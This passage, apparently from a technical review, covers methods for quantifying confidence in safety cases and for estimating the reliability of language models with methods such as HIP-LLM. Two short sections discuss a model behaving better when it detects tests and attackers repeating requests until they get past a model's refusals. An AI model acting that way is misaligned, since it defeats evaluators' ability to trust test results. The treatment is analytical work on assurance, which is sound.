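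Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in various industries. The most common ways of assessing confidence were reviews by colleagues or others, defeaters and checklists. Participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The obstacles they mentioned were extra work, poor guidance, subjective results and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) also describes the extra effort as a barrier to adopting numerical methods.

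Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the interviews cannot show how common each method is across an industry. The interviews do suggest that practitioners are more willing to look for specific doubts than to calculate an overall level of confidence.

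## Combining confidence across many claims

A regulator may require 99% confidence in the top claim of a safety case, but assessors usually judge the evidence and reasoning one piece at a time. They then need a rule for combining these judgements into a confidence in the top claim. For three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, published rules give results from 55% to 99.7%.

### Adding doubts or multiplying confidence

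Suppose the claim that a protection system is safe enough rests on three subclaims: the specification is complete (95% confidence), the program meets it (90%) and the hardware runs the program correctly (98%). If the reasoning step is deductive, the top claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false. The chance that at least one of several things is wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

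doubt in the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The doubts here are 5%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 17%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 83%. This "sum of doubts" rule holds however the subclaims are related. In the worst case, no two subclaims are ever false together, so the chance that at least one is false is the full 17%.

The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent. The chance that all three are true is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 83.8%. If one misunderstanding could make several of them false, the chance that all three are true is higher and can reach 90%, the confidence in the least certain subclaim.

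The product rule and the sum of doubts both give lower confidence in the top claim as an argument grows. Diemert and Weber counted the parts of six published assurance cases and found an average of 110 items of evidence. If an assessor had 99% confidence in each of 110 items and the top claim needed all of them, the product rule would give 33% and the sum of doubts would give zero. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim using the sum of doubts, the assessor would need more than 99.95% confidence in each item.

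Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both rules for Assurance 2.0 but now think they are of limited use, because the results are always low and hardly depend on the argument's content. A second test method that confirms the first should increase confidence, but under either rule it counts as one more thing that could be wrong.

### Choosing a rule for each step

Their revised method, published in December 2025 and updated in March 2026, uses a different rule for each kind of reasoning step. They describe the doubt in a claim as a set of "concerns", which are specific scenarios in which the claim is false, each with some probability. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns. The combined confidence from several subclaims depends on how much the concerns they eliminate overlap.

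For subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, the old and new rules give these results:

| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent reasons for the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |
| Overlapping: the strongest covers everything the others cover | The highest confidence | 90% |
| Separate: each covers its own share of the risk, here 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
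| Sequential: each step depends on the one before | Product of conditional confidences, here 90%, 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| All needed and independent | Product | 61.2% |
| All needed, relationship unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |

The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the step's side-claim. If the inference itself is not certain, the assessor can multiply by a further factor. For example, 80% confidence in a subclaim, 90% confidence in the side-claim and an inference factor of 0.95 give a confidence of 68.4%.

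### Diverse evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the diverse case with the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that programmers have disabled. Such code is hazardous because a fault might make it run. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the claim remains in doubt only where both have missed something:

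doubt = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence is therefore 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent enough, confidence falls to 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%.

The 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the multiplication assumes zero confidence in the main claim whenever the side-claim is false. But if static analysis only repeats what testing found, the testing still supports the claim with 95% confidence. Overall confidence is then 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%. The 89.5% is safe as a lower limit but misleading as a guide to whether the static analysis was worth doing.

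The product of doubts can also be too optimistic, because it ignores what the assessor believed before seeing either result. Suppose the assessor was already 80% confident, and either testing alone or static analysis alone would raise this to the figures above. The initial odds are 4 to 1. Testing multiplies them by 4.75, and static analysis multiplies them by 2.25. If the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives final odds of about 43 to 1, or 97.7%. The remaining 2.3% doubt is more than four times the product of doubts, because the rule counts the initial 80% twice, once in each figure. With an initial confidence of 50%, Bayes' theorem gives 99.4%, and the rule is almost right.

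### Separate hazards, overlapping subclaims and sequences

An argument over hazards usually has one subclaim per hazard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 90.5%

A side-claim at 99%, that the three parts are separate and cover all the risk, reduces this to 89.6%.

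The weighted average gives the probability that the system will handle a dangerous situation if one occurs, because only one of the three situations will have arisen. It should not be used for the claim "The design controls every hazard", which is true only if all three parts are true. That claim cannot be more probable than its least probable part, so confidence in it is at most 80%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a guaranteed minimum of only 65%. Safety cases often claim that every hazard is controlled, so an assessor should check the wording before taking an average.

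When one subclaim covers everything another does, the weaker one adds nothing and the assessor uses the higher figure. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but the rule gives a cautious answer when nobody can justify assuming independence.

When a sequence of steps must all succeed, multiplying their probabilities gives the exact probability that they all do, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. A later section covers an example, a calculation by Barrett and colleagues about responding to AI-assisted cyber attacks.

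Developers may decide to accept some doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors ignore these if their combined risk is negligible, but warn that minor doubts can accumulate. For example, ten static analysis warnings that people have to review by hand might be acceptable where a hundred would not. If each reviewed warning has a 0.1% chance of hiding a real fault, the sum of doubts for a hundred of them could reach 10%.

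### The cost of wrongly assuming independence

If two diverse subclaims each have 49% confidence, multiplying their doubts gives a combined doubt of 26%, or 74% confidence. The true confidence is 49% if the subclaims eliminate exactly the same concerns, and 98% if they have no concerns in common. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this kind of error can be larger when confidence is low.

That is true of the confidence figure, but a safety case depends on the size of the remaining doubt, and there the error grows as confidence rises:

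| Confidence in each of two subclaims | Doubt if they are independent | Doubt if they overlap completely | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 26% | 51% | 2 |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

A shared cause of error makes the product of confidences too pessimistic when a claim needs every subclaim to be true. It makes the product of doubts too optimistic when the subclaims are alternative reasons for the same claim, and this is the more dangerous mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who are unsure how the subclaims are related to try several rules and investigate further if the results differ much.

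### Modelling dependence with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network, or Bayesian belief network, represents dependence directly in a diagram, where each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow leads from one fact to another that depends on it. For each node, the assessor gives its probability under every combination of the facts that lead into it. Software then applies Bayes' theorem to the whole network.

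In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, both the program and the test oracle depend on the specification, which is 99% likely to be correct:

| Specification | Chance that the program is correct | Chance that the oracle is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99% | 95% |
| Incorrect | 50% | 2% |

Summing over the possibilities gives a 1.5% probability that the program is wrong and a 5.9% probability that the oracle is wrong. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.09% of the time. In the network, both are wrong 0.54% of the time, six times as often, because a bad specification can make both wrong.

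A fourth node shows whether the program passes its tests. The assessor gives these chances of a pass:

| | Correct oracle | Incorrect oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect program | 5% | 30% |

After a pass, doubt about the program falls from 1.5% to 0.22%. It would fall further, to 0.10%, if the overall probabilities were the same but there were no link between the program and the oracle.

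The network also lets an assessor compare possible improvements. Bloomfield and Rushby add a review of whether the specification is testable, since a testable specification is more likely to lead to a correct oracle. With their inputs, an incorrect program passes its tests 14% of the time. Requiring a good result from the review before testing starts reduces this to about 8%.

Their own report gives the first of these figures as 33%, which cannot be right because no entry for an incorrect program is above 30%. Perhaps the printed table differs from the one in their software. Either way, the mistake is hard to notice even in a network of four nodes, and real networks are much larger.

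Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inputs as invented and value the network mainly for making people think about how claims depend on each other. An ordinary safety argument does not record these dependencies, so software cannot derive a useful network from it. They therefore recommend networks only for steps where the dependencies are complicated.

### Arguments with two legs

Some standards recommend supporting a claim with two separate lines of argument, or "legs", in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. A 1997 British defence standard, for example, suggested combining a logical proof with statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network to study how much the second leg adds.

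Consider an argument with two legs, both supporting the claim that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻³. The first leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, which depends on the oracle being correct. The second is a formal verification that the program meets its specification, which depends on the specification being correct. In this example, a faulty oracle passes every test, and any program passes verification against an incorrect specification.

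In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, so the second leg removes almost two-thirds of the doubt left by the first. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, about a third of the correct figure. One reason is the double counting described earlier, since this assessor was about 80% confident before seeing either leg.

The example's numbers are also favourable. They imply a 10% chance that the specification and oracle are both wrong, compared with 17.5% if the two were independent. One would normally expect both to be wrong more often than independence implies, because engineers derive the oracle from the specification. If the chance that both are wrong is 25%, with the same overall confidence in each, Littlewood and Wright's formula gives a combined doubt of about 9%.

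Another example does include such a link. The specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%. A developer who already had the test results would gain very little from paying for the verification.

### How supporting evidence can lower confidence

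Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful second leg makes the overall argument weaker:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Either leg alone raises confidence, but adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

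This result follows from the assessor's other beliefs. The assessor is 99.97% sure that the specification is correct, but thinks that a program written to a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of being perfect. An imperfect program would almost certainly fail verification against a correct specification. Successful verification is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct but certain if it is wrong, so it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to about 4%. The assessor also thinks that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is nearly always wrong too, in which case the long run of successful tests is very weak evidence.

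A one-out-of-two protection system is at least as reliable as its better channel. Littlewood and Wright had expected arguments to behave in the same way, but they concluded that a two-legged argument can give less confidence than its stronger leg alone. The product of doubts cannot represent this effect because, before any adjustment for the side-claim, it always gives at least as much confidence as the stronger leg.

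This example also came from their search for surprising cases, and some of the beliefs in it seem unrealistic. They found no example of the reverse, in which successful tests weaken an argument that already includes a successful verification. They proved that this cannot happen in their model when the claim is that the system is perfect.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the two by letting an assessor divide a total belief of 1 among "the claim is true", "the claim is false" and "it could be either". The share given to "true" is the belief in the claim. Adding the "could be either" share gives the claim's plausibility, which is the most that one could believe it without contradicting the evidence.

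Suppose two items of evidence bear on the claim that a dangerous event has a probability below one in a million. One is a fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of component failures that could cause the event. The other is a set of test results. Dempster's rule combines them as follows:

1. Multiply each share from the first item by each share from the second.
2. Put each product where the two items agree. A "true" combined with an "either" counts as "true".
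3. Discard the products in which one item says "true" and the other says "false".
4. Rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.

| | True | False | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Test results | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

For example, the products for "true" are 0.7 × 0.5, 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.5, which add up to 0.66. The conflicting products add up to 0.19, so rescaling divides 0.66 by 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, which gives a combined belief of 0.815. The combined plausibility is 0.889.

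The rule assumes that the items are independent. The rescaling also removes any sign of conflict between them, although a safety engineer would want to know why two analyses of the same event give different results. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

Subjective logic, a related approach, represents each opinion as shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses it to build a network of opinions that follows the structure of the argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic to revise confidence while a system is running.

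### Graydon and Holloway's critique

Graydon and Holloway's NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), examined twelve of the many methods researchers had proposed for combining confidence across claims. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages.

They looked first for evidence that the methods work. Most of the papers gave only a worked example with a plausible answer, and only two methods had any empirical support:

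- Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of short arguments. On a five-point scale, their method differed from the students' judgements by about one point, which was roughly how much the students differed from themselves when they repeated the task. But the experimenters had also used the students' answers to set the method's parameters.
- Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. None of them had data on whether it did.

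Graydon and Holloway repeated the published examples, changed the inputs, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. The papers on two of the other methods contained no example they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for this test.

Many of the failures occur because strong evidence in one place hides a serious problem in another. Ayoub and colleagues' Dempster–Shafer method gives a belief of 0.80 in the safety of a system with 21 hazards when there is good evidence that every hazard is controlled. If the evidence instead shows that one hazard is probably uncontrolled, the belief falls only to 0.77. If the analyst then describes 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the belief drops to 0.08.

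In a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, the claim that a system is safe depends on the developers having eliminated two known hazards (90% confidence) and on the hazard list being complete:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who was almost certain the list had gaps would still report 86% confidence in safety. The results imply that an incomplete list invalidates the argument only about 4% of the time in this network. Zhao and colleagues had called the relevant table of probabilities "very arbitrary" and said that, in practice, experts should discuss it.

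Other problems are specific to one method. Nair and colleagues' questionnaire asks whether there is information about the competence of the people who compiled a hazard log. Graydon and Holloway point out that records proving those people incompetent would justify a confident "yes". A network from the European research project SERENE has separate nodes for how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, so it cannot distinguish a system with frequent minor failures from one with frequent catastrophic failures.

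Graydon and Holloway argue that a method's proponents must show that typical analysts get trustworthy answers from it. They do not claim that probability theory is wrong or that a method must be perfect to be useful. Most of the papers also give no guidance on how an assessor should use the answer, so a reader cannot tell whether 80% confidence is enough to put a system into service. Until there is stronger evidence, Graydon and Holloway see no justification for basing such decisions on these methods.

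### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby say their revised method avoids all these counterexamples, mainly because Assurance 2.0 includes a soundness check before any calculation. A subclaim that is probably false would fail this check, so strong evidence elsewhere could not hide the problem.

For the hazard-list example, they also point to their rule of multiplying by the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, the top claim gets 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. At 0.1% it would get 0.09%, although they expect reviewers to reject such an argument first. (Their reply gives the lowest confidence in the list as 0.01%, but the NASA study used 0.1%.)

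The new rule does lower confidence when the hazard list is bad, but the resulting 0.09% makes sense only as the minimum confidence that the argument supports. An assessor who took it as the probability that the claim is true would be almost certain that the system is unsafe. A missing hazard analysis doesn't justify that certainty, because a system can be safe even if nobody has shown it.

The soundness check works well in extreme cases, such as when the evidence contradicts a subclaim, but it is less helpful when reviewers must decide whether a moderately doubtful subclaim is good enough. Suppose an argument has 20 subclaims that carry equal shares of the risk, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 60% in the last. If the reviewers reject the last one, the assessment stops. If they accept it as true, the weighted average is 97%, only two points lower than if all 20 were at 99%. The result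 depends almost entirely on a yes-or-no judgement made outside the calculation, and reviewers do not have to state the minimum confidence they would accept.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the calculation can itself reveal a weak subclaim that reviewers accepted. This works only if somebody looks at the individual figures instead of the total. They also suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as indicators, because both are sensitive to weak subclaims. In this example the product is about 50% and the sum of doubts guarantees only 41% confidence, so either would prompt reviewers to check the subclaims again.

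Graydon and Holloway also objected that averages depend on how an author divides up the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because arguments usually divide in a natural way and confidence in smaller pieces would change. Their use of weights answers the objection better, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the original. However, the assessor then has to justify the weights and may have no data for doing so.

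The reply therefore answers most of the individual counterexamples but not the main criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no evidence that different assessors would reach similar figures for the same case, or that cases with higher figures turn out to be safer. They recommend using the figures for more modest purposes than deciding whether to accept a system, such as comparing arguments, finding where confidence is weakest and deciding how much assurance work to do on less critical systems. Rough figures are enough for these purposes, provided that the errors affect all the options in a similar way.

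### Testing the methods since 2016

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests that a good method of calculating confidence should pass. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument. It should also give similar results when applied to different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Finally, over a large historical record, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. This last test is the most important, but it is also the hardest to carry out because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential. The first test would need only a few teams and one argument.

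Some later work addresses another of their concerns, that the methods might take too much effort on a full-sized case. Diemert and Weber estimated the effort for an argument with about 350 nodes. For each reasoning step, one Bayesian-network method requires the user to choose between "and" and "or", weight each subclaim, and estimate the chance that the claim is false even if every subclaim is true. They estimated that this would take 14 hours in total if software supplied sensible default values, compared with 26 hours for a Dempster–Shafer method and 13 for Certus, their own method, which uses verbal levels of belief.

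These estimates come from a model rather than from timing real users. The model allows 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step and five minutes for each item of evidence, and it assumes that four steps in five need no special thought. The effort looks manageable if those assumptions are right. But the default values save time by letting users skip the judgements about dependence that affect the answer most, and the study does not examine whether the results are accurate.

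In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) use no numbers. They object that a probability does not show how much knowledge it is based on. In their method, a claim is "true" or "false" only if the evidence for that verdict is consistent, unambiguous, from a trusted source and obtained by a recognised method. Otherwise it is "uncertain", unless the assessor can treat it as an assumption that somebody will control. If the justification for a reasoning step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain too, regardless of the values of the subclaims.

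Hafver and colleagues tried this method on a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs. The tool matched human experts on a set of test images, but experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person. That doubt makes the top claim uncertain, so the developers know what to investigate next. A trivial doubt would have the same effect as a serious one, which Hafver and colleagues defend by saying that nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it. They had not yet tested the method on real cases.

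## Applying the statistics to machine-learned systems

The crack-finding tool matched experts on test photographs, but those photographs might not represent real inspections. The same doubt applies to any failure bound for a machine-learned system. A reactor's protection system has one narrow job and a written specification, whereas a general-purpose language model has neither. An assessor therefore has to decide what the bound will apply to before collecting any test results.

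### Demands, failures and users

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a "task" as the demand, meaning a sequence of related prompts with one goal. If a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, for example, each finished letter is one task. A single prompt would be a poor choice of demand here, because a doctor may ask for several corrections and each reply depends on the earlier ones.

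The assessor also has to define failure, because any failure rate for a language model depends on the scoring rule. In a test on 257 short Python problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% when only its first attempt counted and 49.4% when any of three attempts could count. The hospital could count every error in a letter or only errors in a medicine or dose that could harm the patient. The second definition gives a lower rate and is closer to what a safety case needs.

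The operational profile depends on whose use the claim covers. A vendor may want a figure for all its customers, while a hospital needs one for its own patients. A children's hospital would need another, because its patients take different medicines and doses.

Language models also add randomness that the urn model left out. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Each ball in the urn then has its own chance of turning out black, and the pfd is the average of these chances, weighted by the operational profile. The earlier formulas still work if testers draw a new demand at random each time.

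The statistics don't work if testers run a few prompts many times. Suppose the model always fails on one prompt in a thousand. A test of 5,000 random prompts has a 99.3% chance of including at least one that fails. A test that runs 100 random prompts 50 times each also produces 5,000 results, but its chance of including a failing prompt is only about 10%.

### Early proposals for neural networks

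Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using CBI for networks that classify inputs such as camera images and do not change during operation. They pointed out that machine-learning researchers already had a measure equivalent to the pfd, the generalisation error:

G = Σ 1[the network mislabels x] × OP(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x, and OP(x) is the probability of meeting x in real use. The bracketed term is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. G is therefore the probability of a wrong label on a random input from real use, which is the pfd if every wrong label counts as a failure.

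In this proposal, evidence from data collection, training and verification supports a limited prior belief about G, and the assessor then updates that belief on operating data using CBI. To connect the development work to the prior, Zhao and colleagues divided the error into three parts:

- The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. It is above zero if people disagree about the right label for some inputs.
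- The approximation error is how much worse the best network of the chosen design would be.
- The estimation error is how much worse the trained network is than the best network of that design.

They saw development as an attempt to reduce the second and third parts to zero. An assessor could have some confidence that the attempt had succeeded, much as an assessor of conventional software might have some confidence that a program is perfect.

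This kind of perfection is less useful than the original kind. Suppose people split evenly over the right label for 0.2% of images. Any classifier is then wrong about half the time on those images, so even the best possible one has a pfd of 10⁻³. It would eventually fail, so a probability of this kind of perfection doesn't give the assessor the guarantee for a whole operating life that the original kind does.

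It is also hard to see what evidence could show that training had found exactly the best network. Zhao and colleagues suggest formal verification of robustness as one source. This can show that a network handles small changes to a particular input correctly, but they accept that such local results cannot justify a safety claim for a whole system.

In their paper, they called for further study but believed that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare. Salako and Zhao's later work on correlated tests showed that this belief was too optimistic.

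Dong and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a longer study of safety arguments for machine-learning components in 2023. Zhao then worked with Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and others on a method for language models.

### How HIP-LLM builds an estimate

That method, HIP-LLM, appeared in November 2025 and was revised in January 2026. It estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. Its three levels are the whole model, domains such as coding, and subdomains such as data-science problems in Python. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, because similar tasks probably rely on the same skills. The method treats different domains as independent.

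For each domain, the prior has an expected success rate, μ, and a strength, ν, which is the number of test results that the prior is worth. If μ and ν were known, the estimate for a subdomain with C successes in N tasks would be

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

If μ = 0.8 and ν = 30, a subdomain with 10 successes in 20 tasks has an estimated success rate of 68%, well above its observed 50%. With 500 successes in 1,000 tasks, the estimate is 51%, because the data outweigh the prior.

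Assessors rarely know μ and ν, so HIP-LLM gives μ a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and ν a Gamma distribution with parameters c and d. The assessor states an interval for each of the four parameters instead of a single value. Every combination of values within the intervals defines a complete prior. The software tries 160 combinations for each domain, updates each prior on the test results and reports the range of answers.

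Intervals can include beliefs that the assessor does not hold. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represent an expected success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 with intervals of 8 to 18 for *a* and 2 to 4 for *b*. The expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so these intervals also allow a rate of 8/12, or 0.67. That error is cautious, but an assessor should check which beliefs the chosen intervals imply.

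The last step averages the subdomains into domains and the domains into a figure for the whole model, with weights from the operational profile.

### Results on four benchmarks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, all since superseded, on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks that they grouped as "reasoning". They had no data on real use, so they set the weights by the size of each benchmark. They say plainly that this is only a demonstration and that such weights are unsuitable for real deployments. The bottom row of this table applies their weights to the raw success rates:

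| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (basic Python) | 3% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 12% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 41% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 44% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Weighted average | | 80% | 68% | 81% | 81% |

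The weights matter most for a model with uneven results. GPT-4o succeeds on about 87% of the reading tasks if RACE-H questions make up 10% of the tasks, and on about 59% if they make up 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same change lowers the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

The paper gives all four models an expected success rate of roughly 80% to 87% on the next task, with GPT-4o close behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-4o's raw results imply 68%, and the prior is too weak to explain the difference because the reading benchmarks contain thousands of questions. The ranking of the models is therefore unreliable. Even at the reported rates, a model would complete ten tasks in a row only about 11% to 25% of the time.

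### HIP-LLM against its baselines

To measure accuracy, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system whose true success rate was 0.586. They compared HIP-LLM with two simple Beta models and with HiBayES, an earlier method that also shares information between subdomains but uses a single uninformative prior. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct operational profile, the results were:

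| Method | Median estimate | Error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model, uniform prior | 0.578 | 0.008 | 0.549–0.606 |
| Beta model, prior centred on the true values | 0.580 | 0.006 | 0.554–0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.575 | 0.011 | 0.546–0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574–0.582 | 0.004–0.012 | 0.545–0.610 |

HIP-LLM is not clearly more accurate here, since its range of errors includes the errors of all three other methods. Unlike them, it shows how much the answer depends on the prior. Using benchmark sizes instead of the correct profile raised the uniform-prior model's error from 0.008 to 0.013, so the wrong profile affected the error more than the choice among these methods did.

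With 19,000 tasks, HIP-LLM's reported error in one comparison is at most 0.0006, against about 0.005 for the others. However, some of the large-sample figures cannot be right, and until somebody resolves this, they are not good evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate. With the correct profile, the paper gives HIP-LLM medians of 0.578 to 0.580 and a 90% interval of 0.583 to 0.602, but by its definition that interval must contain every median.

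### A range of posteriors and a worst case

HIP-LLM covers only priors built from Beta and Gamma curves, and only the combinations that the software tests, whereas CBI searches every prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. These smooth curves poorly represent a belief such as "the model is probably excellent, but there is a 10% chance of one particular hidden fault". The ends of HIP-LLM's range are therefore not guaranteed limits.

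The choice of prior matters little when a model fails on a fifth of its tasks, because the data soon outweigh the prior. It could matter a great deal for rare failures, as it did when a Beta prior made testing a reactor system seem unnecessary. Success rates on the benchmarks were between 42% and 91%, so these results do not show how HIP-LLM would perform when the claim is a failure probability of 10⁻³.

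For cautious decisions, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using the lowest median, which is 0.574 in the table. But under the prior that produces this median, the true success rate is as likely to be below 0.574 as above it. The lower end of the 90% interval, 0.545, is a safer choice, because every prior tried gives at least 95% confidence that the true rate is higher.

### Agents and memory

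HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and that no result affects the next. It therefore does not cover agents that remember earlier work, or long sequences of tool use in which one task affects another.

To examine what happens when a model keeps its memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, in which the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then represented the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate on BoolQ from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945, and found that the estimates rose smoothly. But this experiment does not test for dependence between results, which is a different problem from a change in the success rate. If one early mistake can spoil the next 50 tasks, 300 results contain much less information than 300 independent ones.

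An assessor can sometimes avoid the problem by treating an agent's whole job as one demand and resetting the agent afterwards. Kher and colleagues score complete runs this way on two agent benchmarks, with 15 household tasks in a simulated environment and 27 questions that require web searches. But long jobs provide few demands. By the classical rule, even 27 different jobs without a failure would support a pfd bound of only about 0.16 at 99% confidence.

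### Users who look for failures

Statistical testing assumes that demands arrive at random, but a malicious user chooses them. If a model always refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests and never refuses the other, its average refusal rate is 99%, yet anyone who finds that request succeeds every time. A user can also succeed by repeating a request when the model's answers vary at random. A request that gets past the model's refusals 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent attempts.

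Kher and colleagues estimate how a model performs on the worst prompt in a set as well as on average. They ran GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts. It behaved the same way on nearly all of them, though it seldom refused some. Their worst case covers only the prompts in the set, whereas an attacker can write new ones. A safety case that uses a failure bound from ordinary use should therefore state that the bound excludes deliberate attacks.

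### Models that behave differently in tests

A model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave better in tests. The cap on confidence from the earlier nuclear example then applies, where c is the probability that the model is worse than the bound and its test behaviour hides this.

The cap is much lower for a system that the assessor did not trust at the start. With c at 5%, the nuclear assessor, who began with 70% confidence in perfection, could still reach 93%, but one who started at 10% cannot exceed about 67%. Drawing tests from real records, or grading a random sample of real work, gives the model fewer clues, which is a reason to set c lower.

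### Graders that make mistakes

At the hospital, a pharmacist who spends ten minutes on each letter would need about 770 hours to check 4,602 letters, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. Kher and colleagues point out that when a grader's verdicts are themselves random, the measured rate describes the whole evaluation process and not just the model under test.

If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of good letters, it will reject about 46 of the 4,602, which the pharmacist can check in a day. Checking the rejected letters will not reveal failures that the grader missed, so the pharmacist could also plant dangerous errors in good letters, as in the reactor example. If the grader caught all 59 of 59 planted errors, that would support 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. But if the model and the grader learned from similar data, they may both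 misread the same unusual prescription, and the pharmacist may not think of planting that error.

### Frequent updates

A constant pfd requires what Zhao and colleagues call a frozen system in an unchanging environment. Vendors often replace language models, and a hospital may change the instructions it gives the model. Kher and colleagues' results apply to specific releases, such as the GPT-4o mini release of 18 July 2024.

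The hospital could repeat the whole test after each update. This is more practical for a language model than for a reactor, because testers can run thousands of sessions in parallel, which leaves grading as most of the work. Alternatively, the hospital could argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. This is harder after retraining than after repairing one known fault, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input.

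### What prior confidence can rest on

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that assessors can justify the prior confidence that CBI needs for a learned component. For conventional software, that confidence comes from understanding how the program works and from evidence about its construction, but nobody has a comparable understanding of a large neural network. Zhao and colleagues hoped that evidence from training and verification could justify the confidence instead, but they did not show how to turn that evidence into a defensible number.

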